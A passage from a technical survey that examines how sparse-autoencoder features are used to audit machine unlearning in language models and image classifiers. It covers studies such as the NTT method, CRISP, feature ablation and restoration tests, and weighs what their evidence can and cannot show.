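They also caution that calling a feature exclusive to one model is a claim about representation, not about what either model knows. When they found a feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives in Qwen but not in Llama, they did not conclude that Llama lacked the concept. Similarly, an unlearned model could lack the original's hazard feature and still represent the hazardous knowledge along other directions.

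## Which unlearning methods leave features active

Very few researchers have used an SAE to compare language models after different kinds of unlearning. The most direct comparison is by Yamashita, Ito and colleagues at NTT (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*. They ran it to support their own unlearning method. The features they measured indicate whether a name is familiar to the model, rather than representing facts about the person.

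### Features for familiar and invented names

Yamashita and colleagues have no retain-only model for real celebrities, so they use invented names as a substitute. If a model has forgotten Harry Potter, its activations for "Who is Harry Potter?" should resemble the original model's activations for a question about an invented person, such as "Who is Jaime Vasquez?"

To find suitable features, they collect real names from sources such as Wikipedia and invented names from sources such as TOFU. They feed each name to the original model and read the SAE at the name's last token. Let $r_j^{\text{known}}$ and $r_j^{\text{unknown}}$ be the shares of real and invented names on which feature $j$ fires. Its recognition score is

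$$s_j=r_j^{\text{known}}-r_j^{\text{unknown}}.$$

Suppose one feature fires on 90 per cent of real names and 15 per cent of invented ones. Its score is the difference, 0.75, which makes it a "known" feature. A feature that fires on 5 per cent of real names and 60 per cent of invented ones scores −0.55 and is an "unknown" feature. A feature that responds to surnames in general might fire on 95 per cent of real names and 93 per cent of invented ones, and its score of 0.02 would be too close to zero to count as either. The idea comes from Ferrando and colleagues (2024), who found that "known" and "unknown" features are most prominent in deeper layers.

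A high score doesn't prove that a feature responds to familiarity. Famous people's names may differ from invented ones in other ways, such as how common the surnames are. If the feature responds partly to the form of a name, it would still activate somewhat in a model never trained on any mention of the person.

### Accuracy after unlearning

Yamashita and colleagues compared their own method with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, using the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They trained three variants of each older method: one on descriptive text about the person, one on the full name, and one on only the name's last token.

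They checked each model every ten epochs, up to 200, and kept the last version before accuracy on the retain questions fell by more than 10 per cent. These were the shares of questions about 100 forgotten people that the models still answered correctly, with the range across the three variants:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.1% | 80.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 65.5–69.1% | 71.6–75.3% |
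| NPO | 69.3–75.4% | 73.9–76.5% |
| RMU | 56.9–79.2% | 73.9–75.1% |
| The NTT method | 46.8% | 57.1% |

The NTT method did best, but none of these models had forgotten the people, and the method's advantage depended on how the questions were asked. On plain questions, the Llama model trained with the NTT method answered 37.9 per cent correctly, compared with 66.7 per cent for gradient ascent on the last token. On adversarial prompts, which use tricks such as role play or another language, the figures were 56.3 and 58.6 per cent. The gap shrank from about 29 points to about two, which suggests that the model still held much of the knowledge it failed to show on plain questions after NTT training.

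### Feature readings for 20 forgotten people

The feature comparison used different versions of the models. Yamashita and colleagues wanted to see what remained once a model had stopped giving correct answers about the forgotten person, so they used the version at which accuracy on that person reached zero, or the version after 200 epochs if it never did. They acknowledge that pushing methods like gradient ascent this far often severely damages other knowledge, so the comparison describes models that few developers would want to release.

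The audit measured how often ten features at each layer fired when each unlearned model processed the names of 20 people it was meant to forget. These were the five features with the highest recognition scores at that layer and the five with the lowest.

On Llama, the NTT method made the known features less active and the unknown features more active. The gradient-ascent variants partly suppressed the known features but did not make the unknown features more active. Differences between the methods were relatively small in the early layers, as Ferrando and colleagues' finding would predict. Yamashita and colleagues show the frequencies by layer only in charts. An appendix has similar charts for NPO and RMU on Llama and for all the methods on Gemma, but the text describes no specific results from them. The written results on ordinary unlearning therefore cover only gradient ascent on Llama.

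The feature readings alone don't establish Yamashita and colleagues' conclusion that a model still recognises the forgotten people after gradient ascent. A recognised name would activate the known features as usual, and an unfamiliar name would activate the unknown features. If both groups are fairly inactive, the name fits neither case. Gradient ascent may have left recognition partly intact, or it may have disturbed the activations so much that the dictionary no longer describes them. Measurements of reconstruction error, or of random features with similar activity, would help separate these explanations, but Yamashita and colleagues report neither.

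The measure is also coarse, because each average combines only 100 readings (five features for each of 20 names) and each reading records only whether a feature fired. A feature whose activation dropped from 10 to 0.1 would still count as active if 0.1 were above the SAE's threshold. RMU's results are harder to interpret because the vector it adds can silence or activate features regardless of what they represent.

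A second test, which uses no SAE, gives better support to the conclusion about gradient ascent. Yamashita and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a forgotten name and multiplied it by the model's embedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in RWKU's passages about the person, after excluding common words and word fragments. If $T_{50}$ is the set of top tokens and $A$ the set of related ones, the attribute rate is

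$$\text{attribute rate}=\frac{|T_{50}\cap A|}{50}.$$

For Stephen King, related tokens might include "horror" and "novel". If ten of the top 50 tokens were related to him, the rate would be 20 per cent. On Llama, gradient ascent left the average rate for 20 people almost unchanged, even though the model had lost most or all of its correct answers. The NTT method reduced the rate substantially, mainly in the middle and later layers.

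This is reasonable evidence that gradient ascent at least partly suppresses information about a person rather than removing it. But related words don't show that a model has kept specific facts, since it could still associate Stephen King with horror after losing the titles and dates that the questions cover.

### CRISP

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) presents another unlearning method that uses SAE features. Its feature-level analysis describes the features that the method selects but doesn't report how active they are after unlearning, which an auditor would need to know.

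CRISP selects features in two steps. For each feature it counts the tokens on which the feature fires in hazardous text, subtracts the count for harmless text from the same field, and keeps the features with the largest differences. From these it keeps features whose total activation is at least three times as large on the hazardous text. It then fine-tunes a small set of added weights to reduce

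$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}=\operatorname{mean}_{t}\,\operatorname{mean}_{i\in S}\big[f_i(t)+\lambda\,c(t)\big],$$

where $S$ is the set of selected features and $c(t)$ is the average activation of the entire dictionary on token $t$. In the final settings, $\lambda$ was between 20 and 40, so training also put some pressure on features that CRISP had not selected. Two further terms keep activations close to the original model's on harmless text and on 20 sentences about the subject that a language model wrote.

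Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B against RMU and ELM, a method that makes a model's predictions about a dangerous concept resemble those for a harmless one. They compared the three on accuracy and on the quality of the text, which a language model rated from 0 to 2. These were the results for biology on Llama:

| Method | Hazardous biology questions | School and college biology | MMLU | Fluency |
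|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

CRISP did best overall in this comparison, although the model's text was clearly less fluent than before unlearning. On Gemma, RMU and ELM lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions slightly further, to 27.8 per cent compared with CRISP's 29.7, but they did more damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

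For the feature analysis, Ashuach and colleagues sorted features for the biology task into three groups and listed ten of each, with labels from Neuronpedia:

- Target features are more active on hazardous text. One Llama feature has the label "terms related to viral infections in mammals".
- Benign features are more active on harmless text. They include features for clinical research and for bone conditions.
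- Shared features fire often on both. Many respond to formatting or programming terms.

Ashuach and colleagues report that the features CRISP selects consistently capture harmful biosecurity concepts, with two apparent exceptions in Gemma. Those two are labeled as relating to flowers and financial crises, but they also fire on text about viral replication, and about poisoning and terrorism.

Only five of the ten Gemma labels refer to disease, infection, health crises or vaccines. The others include economic inequality, "ongoing processes and commitments" and technical codes. Some of the five medical labels cover knowledge a safe model should keep, such as vaccines and the effects of COVID-19 on daily life. If the features with these labels were inactive after unlearning, CRISP might have removed too much.

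Ashuach and colleagues do not report activations after unlearning for CRISP, RMU or ELM, on either hazardous or harmless text, so persistence cannot be calculated for any of the three. They acknowledge that residual information may persist in distributed representations, and they leave resistance to adversarial extraction to future work.

### Auditing with the features used in training

Even if CRISP's features were inactive after unlearning, that would be weak evidence of removal, because the training objective rewards making them inactive. The NTT comparison is circular in the same way. The NTT method minimises $\max(z_j+1,\,0)$ for a known feature with raw projection $z_j$, and $\max(-z_j+1,\,0)$ for an unknown one. This pushes the projections of known features down to −1 and those of unknown features up to 1.

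Yamashita and colleagues then measured success on features ranked by the same recognition score, in the same SAEs, and at the last token of the same names as in training. Training used every feature with a score above 0.4 or below −0.4, so the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring features were probably in the training set wherever enough features passed the threshold. The NTT method was therefore almost certain to do well on this test.

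The test could miss information that the known feature doesn't capture. Suppose a familiar name gives an activation of $(3,3)$, an invented one gives $(0,0)$, and later layers can detect familiarity from either number. The known feature depends only on the first number. Training can satisfy the objective by changing the familiar name's activation to $(-1,3)$. The feature is then inactive and its persistence is 0, but the second number is unchanged, so later layers can still detect familiarity from it.

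A different dictionary might have a feature with direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Its activation would fall from 4.2 to 1.8, which is a persistence of 0.43. An auditor with this dictionary would see that much of the signal remains.

CRISP's objective is even easier to satisfy because it penalises features' activations rather than their raw projections. Gemma Scope's SAEs use JumpReLU, so once a projection drops below its feature's threshold, the activation is zero and training no longer pushes the projection down. If the threshold is 2 and training lowers the projection from 6 to 1.9, the feature is inactive but nearly a third of the projection remains.

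Seo and Kim's experiment, described earlier, is a real case in which activation along trained directions fell sharply without a comparable loss of knowledge.

Extreme changes to features can also push activations outside their original range. In one image generator studied in *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), this happened to half the activations when a method multiplied the chosen features by negative numbers. When this happens, an inactive feature doesn't show that the method removed one concept and left the rest intact. CRISP and the NTT method both stop pushing features at a fixed point, so they should carry less of this risk, but neither paper reports the reconstruction error needed to check.

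This affects the comparison between gradient ascent and the NTT method, because only the NTT method was trained to improve the measure used to compare them. The readings for gradient ascent alone are not affected, because gradient ascent doesn't use an SAE.

### What an independent reading would add

A fairer test would use a dictionary that played no part in the unlearning. If hazard features in this second dictionary were also inactive, it would be harder to argue that training had merely moved the information to where the first dictionary does not capture it. Neither paper tried this. Llama Scope has dictionaries of two sizes for every layer, so a partial test would have required no new training. Seo and Kim did train a second SAE for one layer, but they used it to guide a new unlearning run rather than to examine their earlier models.

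Layers that training didn't use could also help. The NTT method trains on all layers, so it leaves none unused. In the biology runs, CRISP suppressed features at every second layer from 4 to 28 in Llama and from 4 to 14 in Gemma. Ashuach and colleagues analysed layers 20, 22 and 24 in Llama and layers 10, 12 and 14 in Gemma, all of which training had used.

The layers in between would be a weak test because each layer only adds to the previous layer's activation, which keeps neighbouring layers similar. The layers after 14 in Gemma would be a more useful test, because if hazard features became active again there, the model would have rebuilt the signal from information that CRISP left in place.

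Yamashita and colleagues could also have checked other tokens. Their method trains on the name alone, so a feature for the person might still fire later in a question, or when a prompt describes the person without naming them. The attribute rate is their only check that doesn't use an SAE, but it is measured at the same token that the NTT method trained on.

An independent dictionary would still need to represent the forgotten knowledge, which is difficult for narrow targets. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, explain why ordinary SAE training tends to neglect them. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated components, each with an average of zero. Let $E_j$ be the average squared length of component $j$, and $C_j$ the fraction of it that the SAE captures. The reconstruction loss is then

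$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}=\sum_j E_j\,(1-C_j).$$

A small improvement on a large component lowers the training loss more than a big improvement on a tiny one. Zehavi and colleagues studied a Qwen model that had learned TOFU's fictitious authors, and removed the three strongest background directions from its forget-set activations. Those three directions had about 329 times as much squared length as the top three that remained. Capturing one per cent more of the background therefore lowers the loss over three times as much as fully capturing the three remaining directions.

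They call this a stylised account and do not claim that ordinary SAEs can never learn a narrow target. What remained after they removed the background was not purely about the forgotten authors.

SCALPEL, a method from Zehavi and colleagues, trains an SAE to give similar features to different wordings of facts about the same author and different features to retain-set text. They use it for unlearning by subtracting the selected features while the model runs. An auditor could train the same kind of SAE on an original model and use it to examine that model after unlearning with another method. Because this SAE learns from labelled forget-set text, the auditor would need to test its features on wordings it had not seen.

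### Evidence from image generators

*Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, a student project by Ellement at the University of Toronto, avoids the circularity by training SAEs on an image generator after a separate method, ESD, had erased concepts from it. Ellement used ESD to make two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, one without Van Gogh's style and the other without cats. Because this is coursework, the results need more caution than those of the published studies.

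Ellement trained an SAE on one layer of each unlearned model. For each concept, he averaged the feature activations over a set of prompts and subtracted the average for generic prompts to get a direction. He then compared directions by their cosine similarity:

| Directions | Before erasing "cat" | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Cat and tiger | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cat and animals in general | 0.90 | 0.98 |
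| Dog and animals in general | 0.59 | 0.87 |

All eight pairs that Ellement measured became more similar. He concludes that the animals had merged into a more general category, which would mean that ESD had affected more than cats. In the other model, the directions for Van Gogh and for art in general had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but he had no figure from before the erasure to compare it with.

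The "before" column comes from the SAE for the model without Van Gogh, not from one for the original generator. The two columns therefore use different SAEs, which can learn different features even from the same model. For example, if the second SAE had a feature that fired on all animal prompts, every cosine could rise without any change in the image generator.

The SAEs also reconstructed activations poorly. When Ellement put the reconstructions back into the generator, a prompt for a dog produced blobs of fur, eyes and paws. Based on the results, he thinks some knowledge of the erased concepts may remain, but he didn't test whether anyone could recover them. He presents the project as an initial case study.

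### The evidence by method

*Suppression or Deletion* (2026) compares 12 methods, but it studies image classifiers and tests whether features can be restored, so the table below leaves it out. The table includes the crosscoder study by Kassem and colleagues, described earlier, which looked for side effects of RMU.

The table also includes Seo and Kim's runs of RMU, gradient ascent, NPO and MDU (a method for diffusion language models). All four changed accuracy so little that an audit would have almost no forgetting to examine.

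| Study | Model | Methods | Measure | Finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamashita and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient ascent | How often known and unknown features fire | Known features partly quieter, unknown features not raised | No table of values, random features or reconstruction error |
| Yamashita and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | NPO and RMU on both models, gradient ascent on Gemma | Same | Charts only | No specific result in the text |
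| Yamashita and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The NTT method | Same | Known features quieter, unknown features raised | Circular: the test uses the training features |
| Ashuach and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B | CRISP, RMU, ELM | Labels of features that CRISP selects; accuracy for all three methods | Many selected features relate to disease | No feature activations after unlearning |
| Kassem and colleagues | Zephyr-7B and two Llama models | RMU | Length of crosscoder decoder directions | Shorter after stronger unlearning | No persistence for hazard features |
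| Seo and Kim | LLaDA-8B | RMU, gradient ascent, NPO, MDU | Accuracy | Almost no change | No feature persistence |
| Ellement (coursework) | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | ESD | Similarity of concept directions | Animal concepts more alike after erasing "cat" | Different SAEs before and after; recovery untested |

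## Ablating and restoring features to test what they carry

Persistence measures how active a feature is, but an auditor also needs to know whether the model relies on that feature to answer questions. The auditor can test this by ablation, which switches the feature off in the original model. If the model still answers correctly, the feature's inactivity in an unlearned model is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. The reverse test, restoration, switches the feature back on in the unlearned model to see whether the correct answers return.

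### Switching off a biology feature

Farrell and colleagues tested feature 9163 of gemma-2b-it, the one for natural selection and mutation, at layer 9 of 18. They picked a WMDP question on what it means that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, mentions selective pressure, and the feature fires mainly on the words of that option. Whenever the feature fired, they replaced its activation with a fixed value:

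| Fixed value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A keeps a probability above 0.99 |
| 0 to −5 | Very little change |
| −10 to −15 | A starts to lose probability to C |
| −18 to −20 | C rises above 0.99 |

Accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop for any value down to −30. Farrell and colleagues conclude that setting features to zero is ineffective and that unlearning requires negative values. Their evidence about zero is limited to one feature and one question. When they changed 10, 20 or 50 features at once in gemma-2-2b-it, they reported results only for negative values.

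For example, suppose the log-odds of A over C are 8 when the feature's activation is 5, and each unit of activation adds 0.4. The feature then contributes 2 of the 8. Setting it to zero leaves log-odds of 6, so if A and C are the only options, the probability of A falls from 0.9997 to 0.9975. Setting it to −20 instead lowers the log-odds by 10, to −2, and the probability to 0.12, because the negative value more than cancels the support for A that came from elsewhere.

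If an auditor received the model with feature 9163 set to zero and believed it had been unlearned, they would measure a persistence of exactly 0 for that feature, yet the model would answer the bat question as confidently as before. Unlike the false silence caused by displaced features, this reading is accurate, because the feature's contribution is missing from that layer. The model can answer the question without it.

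Setting a feature to a negative value is a poor test of what the feature carries, because doing so injects a large vector that could disrupt the model whatever the feature represents. To test for this disruption, Farrell and colleagues used the biology features to detect the topic but injected the decoder directions of random features. In gemma-2-2b-it, the random directions caused much less unlearning and more damage on ordinary text. In gemma-2b-it, they worked as well as the biology features' own directions, so the features may have acted mainly as detectors of biology text in that model.

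A model with no knowledge of the topic should guess, getting the bat question right in about 6 of the 24 orders of the options. With the feature set to a negative value, the model got it right in 5, which is close to guessing. But in the original order it gave C, a wrong answer, a probability above 0.99, which looks more like a false belief than ignorance. Farrell and colleagues say it is unclear which outcome is preferable.

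Some questions are unsuitable for ablation tests. Gemma-2b-it answered 172 questions correctly in every order of the answer options. When Farrell and colleagues removed the question and left only the options, the model still chose the right one every time for 39 of them. It may have used cues such as length, since the longest option is correct in 42 per cent of the WMDP biology questions. If the model doesn't need biology to answer a question, an auditor can't use that question to learn what biology features carry by switching them off.

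### Ablation that does change the output

Switching features off can have a large effect in other settings. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues switched off 20 features tied to birds in an image classifier. Accuracy on birds fell by 95 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other nine classes changed by less than a quarter of a point. A course project, *sparse autoencoder feature ablation for unlearning*, found that switching off one Harry Potter feature in the last layer of Gemma-2-2b clearly worsened the model's answers about him.

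The choice of layer may explain part of the difference from Farrell and colleagues' result. After layer 9 of 18, gemma-2b-it still has nine layers that can retrieve a fact. A feature after the last layer acts almost directly on the next word, so switching it off could block an answer that the model has already computed.

Languages make good test cases because a model's ability to produce a language can be tested separately from its ability to understand it. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output but left its French comprehension and MMLU performance intact. An auditor who saw only an inactive French feature and no French in the output could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had lost the ability to understand French.

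*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion, but its measure, prediction loss, can't distinguish a model that no longer understands a language from one that understands it and avoids writing it. Ablating two features for a language raised the prediction loss much more on text in that language than on other text, which the paper interprets as a loss of specific language capabilities. A model that understands French and avoids writing it would also give each French word a low probability.

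Other evidence fits the idea that these features control which language the model writes. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of two Gemma models switched the output language with up to 90 per cent success. Knowledge of a language is much broader than knowledge of a laboratory method, so these results may not apply to narrow facts. But they show that a feature can respond to a topic and strongly affect the output without storing the model's knowledge of that topic.

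### Knowledge outside the watched features

If $S$ is the set of watched features, an activation vector has four parts:

$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}+\sum_{i\in S}f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\sum_{i\notin S}f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{e}.$$

Ablation usually subtracts only the first sum. The unselected features and the reconstruction error $\mathbf{e}$ pass to the next layer unchanged.

Suppose later layers recall a fact whenever the activation along some direction is above 3. The watched features contribute 4 to it, unselected features contribute 3 and the error contributes 2, for a total of 9. Ablating the watched features leaves 5, so the model still recalls the fact. The model would also still recall it after an unlearning method that silenced only those features, but the audit would give a persistence of 0.

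Unselected features can carry part of a topic for reasons described earlier, such as absorption or a short list. An auditor can look for them by adding features to the list. The error is harder to deal with because no choice of features includes it. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that the error is invisible to any feature-level manipulation, and treats the SAE's fidelity as a limit on what a feature analysis can establish:

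$$\text{fidelity}=1-\frac{\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}-\mathbf{x}\|}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}.$$

Even high fidelity gives little assurance about a narrow topic. If the activation has length 10 and the fidelity is 0.9, the error has length 1, so it could contain all of a hazardous component of length 1.

Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that a suppressed behaviour can return while the targeted features stay suppressed, and that the reconstruction error mainly carries the returning behaviour.

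An auditor can test whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error matters for a given topic by ablating the watched features alone, then ablating them and removing the error as well. If the model still answers correctly after the first step but not after the second, the error may contain the knowledge. But removing the error also harms the model in general, so the auditor should remove a random vector of the same length for comparison and test the model on MMLU questions each time.

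Knowledge that is absent from the activations at one layer can still be in the weights of later layers. Farrell and colleagues say this about their method, which changes activations while the model runs but leaves the weights unchanged.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

Jang and colleagues used restoration to compare 12 unlearning methods. They started with a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of small patches. It was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection. They fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, which have ten classes each, then made it unlearn birds from CIFAR-10 and gas pumps from ImageNette.

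They trained TopK SAEs and worked at layers 8, 9 and 10. For each layer, they:

1. Dropped features that never fired or always fired.
2. Calculated each remaining feature's F1 score for the forgotten class.
3. Kept the 20 features with the highest scores for CIFAR-10, or the top 40 for ImageNette, and matched them between the original and unlearned models.
4. Ran the same image through both models and changed each selected feature in the unlearned one to
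$$\hat f_j=f_j^{\text{unl}}+\alpha\,\big(f_j^{\text{orig}}-f_j^{\text{unl}}\big),\qquad \alpha=10.$$
5. Decoded the edited features and passed the result to the unlearned model's remaining layers.

If accuracy on the forgotten class rose, Jang and colleagues concluded that the method had suppressed the class. The table gives that accuracy for five of the methods, in per cent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 before restoration | CIFAR-10 after, layers 8 / 9 / 10 | ImageNette after, layers 8 / 9 / 10 |
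|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain: fine-tunes the pretrained model again, on the retain set only | 0 | 95.7 / 99.6 / 99.4 | 43.4 / 84.8 / 99.0 |
| SCRUB: alternates between raising the loss on the forget set and lowering it on the retain set | 6.0 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0.3 / 0.5 / 95.9 |
| SalUn: updates the weights most relevant to the forget set | 0 | 63.3 / 72.8 / 96.3 | 33.2 / 97.1 / 100 |
| SSD: shrinks the weights most important to the forget set | 1.3 | between 2.2 and 48.3 | 13.6 / 21.6 / 38.6 |
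| EU-K: resets the last layers and trains them on the retain set | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

On ImageNette, all five methods had reduced accuracy on gas pumps to zero before restoration. Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the 12 methods only suppress a class, while EU-K removes it. They also report much lower restoration for SSD, Bad-T and CF-K.

### Where the restored information comes from

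Restored accuracy is weak evidence of suppression because the inserted values come from the original model. Suppose a bird feature activates at 2 in the original model and 0 in the unlearned one. The formula inserts $0+10\times(2-0)=20$, ten times the original value. If the unlearned model then answers "bird", its later layers still respond to the feature. But the inserted value relies on the original model having recognised the bird, which the unlearned model may no longer be able to do.

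In the library analogy, the tester has brought in a copy of the pulped book from elsewhere and found that visitors can still read it.

The formula also fails when unlearning leaves the features intact. If an unlearning method changes only the last layer, the bird features at layer 8 are the same as before. The difference is zero, so the formula inserts nothing and accuracy stays low. Jang and colleagues' rule wrongly counts this as removal.

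The procedure can even give a feature's activation the wrong sign. If the activation is 3 in the unlearned model and 2 in the original, the formula gives $3+10\times(2-3)=-7$. This might help explain why accuracy for Bad-T on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.5 per cent to below 1 per cent after "restoration". Another possible cause is the decoding step, which replaces the model's activation with an imperfect reconstruction. Jang and colleagues don't report a run that decodes the features without editing them, so the two causes are hard to separate.

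Restoration was generally stronger at later layers on ImageNette. Jang and colleagues suggest that information about a class is concentrated in "semantic bottlenecks", which lie deeper for more complex images. Restoration may also be stronger there because a large signal inserted late in the network passes through fewer layers that could weaken it.

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would at least insert values that the original model produced. A target-absent test would help more. Such a test could insert feature values from a picture of a bird while the unlearned model processes a picture of a truck. If the model answers "bird" as often as it does for real birds, the inserted values alone explain the answer. Jang and colleagues report no such test. They recommend testing restoration "under minimal modifications", which is hard to reconcile with multiplying the difference by ten.

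### The retrained model

The Retrain model gives another reason for doubt. Researchers usually treat retraining without the forget set as the standard for removal, yet restoring features brought this model's accuracy on birds to between 95.7 and 99.6 per cent. Jang and colleagues attribute this to robust features that the model inherited from pretraining and that fine-tuning on the other nine classes did not remove.

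That is plausible, since ImageNet-21K contains many kinds of birds. Retrain is therefore a retain-only model with respect to CIFAR-10, but not with respect to everything it has learned. Jang and colleagues are right that Retrain fails if the aim is to remove all knowledge of birds. But it succeeds by definition at removing the influence of the CIFAR-10 bird pictures, so a test that classifies it as suppression can't detect that influence.

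On the second view, a high restoration score doesn't count against a method unless it is well above Retrain's. SalUn scored below Retrain at all three layers on CIFAR-10. SCRUB scored only slightly above Retrain on CIFAR-10 and below it at all three layers on ImageNette.

Pretraining explains why the middle layers still represent birds, but it doesn't easily explain why the retrained model answers "bird". Researchers usually fine-tune a vision transformer with a new output layer. If Jang and colleagues did so here, the retrained model never saw a picture labelled "bird", and training only taught it to keep the "bird" output low on pictures of the other nine classes. Inserting such large values may push the activation so far from those nine classes that "bird" is left with the highest output. Inserting equally large values for random features would help test this.

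A vision transformer trained from scratch without any pictures of birds would be a better control. If restoration also produced high accuracy in that model, the procedure itself would be supplying the information.

### What EU-K resets

EU-K's zero scores are the main evidence that any of the methods achieves removal, so it matters which layers it changes. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EU-K as a simple baseline. EU-K freezes the early layers, gives the last $k$ layers new random weights, and trains those layers on the retain set. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) describes the same procedure.

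The number of layers varies. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) changes only the final layer, while *Machine unlearning through fine-grained model parameters perturbation* (2024) uses 5 and 10. Jang and colleagues don't state their number. There are two main possibilities for each layer they tested:

- EU-K froze the layer. The original and unlearned models then have identical activations there, so the formula inserts nothing. The score of 0 per cent is uninformative, and the layer still holds all the bird features it held before.
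- EU-K reset the layer. The bird features may then really have disappeared from it, but the score shows only that the later layers, which EU-K also trained without birds, don't turn the inserted values into the answer "bird".

CF-K freezes the same layers as EU-K for a given $k$ but fine-tunes the rest without resetting them. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy on birds went from 12.2 per cent to 0.1, 0.9 and 27.2 per cent after restoration at layers 8, 9 and 10, respectively. The restoration formula should have changed nothing at a frozen layer, so either CF-K had trained these layers or the decoding step altered the predictions.

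Goel and colleagues' own results give reason not to treat the zero as removal. They swapped the labels of some training images between two classes, trained a model on them, and then tried to unlearn the mislabelled images. If the model still confused the two classes, it had not fully forgotten those images. Changing only the last layer removed a small fraction of the information. To count EU-K's result as removal, an auditor would need to know $k$ and examine the unlearned model's activations directly, for example by measuring how active the bird features are before any restoration.

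### A toy network with known features

In a language model, nobody knows for certain which features are real. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, avoid this difficulty with a small network whose inputs are the features. It compresses 16 features into four numbers and then rebuilds them:

$$\mathbf{h}=E\mathbf{x},\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=\operatorname{ReLU}(U\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}).$$

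Here $\mathbf{x}$ lists the strengths of the 16 features, each present one time in ten. With so few dimensions, features have to share directions. In the main experiment, features A and B point in exactly opposite directions.

In this arrangement, deleting B's direction from $\mathbf{h}$ also deletes A's, and doing so more than doubled the error in reconstructing A. If the cosine between two directions is $\rho$, deleting one leaves a share $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length, so 75 per cent remains at a cosine of −0.5 and none at −1.

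Samanta and colleagues then trained the network to keep its B output near zero while still rebuilding the other features. At first they kept the encoder $E$ fixed, which guaranteed that B's signal stayed in $\mathbf{h}$. They used AUROC to measure how well the B output separated inputs with B from inputs without it. AUROC is the chance that a random input with B gets a higher output than a random one without B, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.

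Over 100 networks, the average AUROC after suppression was 0.505. Restoring a single number, the earlier bias for output B, raised it to 0.815, which is still below the average of 0.853 before suppression in a matched group of 30 networks. At a threshold chosen for a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the restored networks detected only 35.5 per cent of the inputs with B.

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which makes the B output large again, but this recovery is false. For example, suppose B at strength 0.5 raises the value before the ReLU by 0.5, A at the same strength lowers it by 0.5, and suppression has moved the bias from −0.1 to −0.8.

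| Input | Value before ReLU | Suppressed output | Output with absolute value | Output with old bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| A only | −1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Using the absolute value raises the output for B from 0 to 0.3, but the change fails on inputs without B. In the real networks, the average AUROC with this change was 0.159, much worse than guessing. Samanta and colleagues would have missed the failure if they had tested only inputs with B.

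The bias test also avoids the main weakness of Jang and colleagues' procedure, which inserts new values for each image, taken from a model that can still recognise the class. The bias is one number, the same for every input, so any information about which inputs contain B has to come from the suppressed network's own activations.

### When restoration fails

A failed restoration is weak evidence of removal. When Samanta and colleagues added a trainable middle layer to the network, restoring the bias raised AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688. The middle layer had changed, so the old output settings no longer matched it.

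Allowing the encoder to change had a stronger effect. The length of B's direction in $\mathbf{h}$ fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias left AUROC at chance. A linear probe also did little better than chance. But boosted decision trees, which can pick up nonlinear patterns, still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise to $\mathbf{h}$ reduced the trees to chance too, so the remaining signal was very faint.

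Most of the weakening came from training the other outputs. Samanta and colleagues trained only the 15 outputs other than B, with no penalty on B, and B's direction shrank to 0.0025. When they also set B to zero in the inputs, its direction kept its full length. They explain this with a simplified model. Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the direction B adds to $\mathbf{h}$, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of B's strength, $n$ the number of outputs, and $H$ a matrix that describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. The loss on those outputs is then

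$$L(\mathbf{v})=L(\mathbf{0})+\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,\mathbf{v}^{\top}H\,\mathbf{v}.$$

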